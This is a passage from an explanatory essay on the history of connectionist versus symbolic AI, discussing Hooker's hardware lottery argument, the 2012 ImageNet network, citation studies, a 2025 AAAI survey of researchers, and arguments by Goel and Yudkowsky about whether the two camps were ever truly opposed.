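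Money and rhetoric can't easily explain such a large gap on a secret test. But in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks multiply large tables of numbers, and in the 2000s researchers found that graphics chips, designed for video games, did this much faster than ordinary processors. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. A year later another team trained one of the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

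Krizhevsky's network supports Hooker's argument. It was a much larger version of a design that Yann LeCun had used to recognize handwritten digits in 1989, and it took five or six days to train on two gaming graphics cards. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the cards' memory and the training time were the main limits on the network's size, and that faster chips and more data would improve the results.

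Hooker's hardware argument is strong on why neural networks won in 2012 and not in 1992, although the contest also needed millions of labelled pictures, which researchers did not have in 1992 either. The argument is weaker on whether another method could have won instead. Any other team could have bought the same graphics cards, so networks may simply have been the best method. Hooker can answer that the other methods had less to gain from those cards, but nobody has shown that they would have won on a different kind of chip.

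The other leading teams in the contest measured edges and textures with formulas that people had designed, then trained a statistical classifier on the measurements. Their defeat is good evidence against designing such measurements by hand. But the contest did not test symbolic AI, so it gives little evidence about whether a machine needs logic to reason.

### Counting citations and opinions

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, used citations to measure the shifts over a longer period. They took the 100 authors cited most often in papers that mention artificial intelligence, and mapped which of them tend to be cited together. Rosenblatt, Hinton and LeCun appear in one group, and Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon in another. A third group consists of other machine learning researchers, such as Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of the support vector machine.

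Cardon and colleagues also compared how many publications cited the connectionists with how many cited the symbolic researchers. The connectionists led at first, the symbolic researchers led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and the connectionists led again by the turn of the century. The contest of 2012 therefore can't have started the shift. Citations are an imperfect measure of belief, though, because people also cite work they disagree with, and an engineer can use a neural network without any opinion about the nature of intelligence.

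For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received survey answers from 475 people, of whom 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Some 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, and an even larger majority doubted that neural networks alone would be enough. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, more than 60% thought that human-level reasoning requires combining neural networks with symbolic AI.

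These results show that most respondents are not pure connectionists, despite the success of neural networks. But the respondents were volunteers from an association that symbolic researchers helped to found in 1979. The survey also predates the mathematical proofs of 2026, and a single survey can't show whether anyone has changed their mind.

### Were there ever two sides?

Goel doubts that the labels "symbolic" and "connectionist" are much help, partly because each camp can interpret the same system to fit its own view. A connectionist may say that an image network contains no prior knowledge, while a symbolic researcher can find plenty in the choice of layers, connections and inputs. They can argue in the same way about AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. In 1988, Goel and two colleagues argued that the hardest part of building an intelligent system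 is working out how to break a task into simpler ones, whichever notation one then uses.

The choice between rules and a neural network determines whether a team has to find experts to write the rules or data and chips to train the network.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that connectionists had gained support by presenting networks as the opposite of logic, so that every failure of logic seemed to count in favour of networks. Even a thousand failed logic programs don't show which of the many alternatives will work. Yudkowsky's history was less careful, since he repeated the story that the exclusive-or result had killed research on networks for a decade. But his objection is sound, and it applies equally to critics of today's networks, because a language model's mistake in reasoning is not evidence that a symbolic system would have got the answer right.
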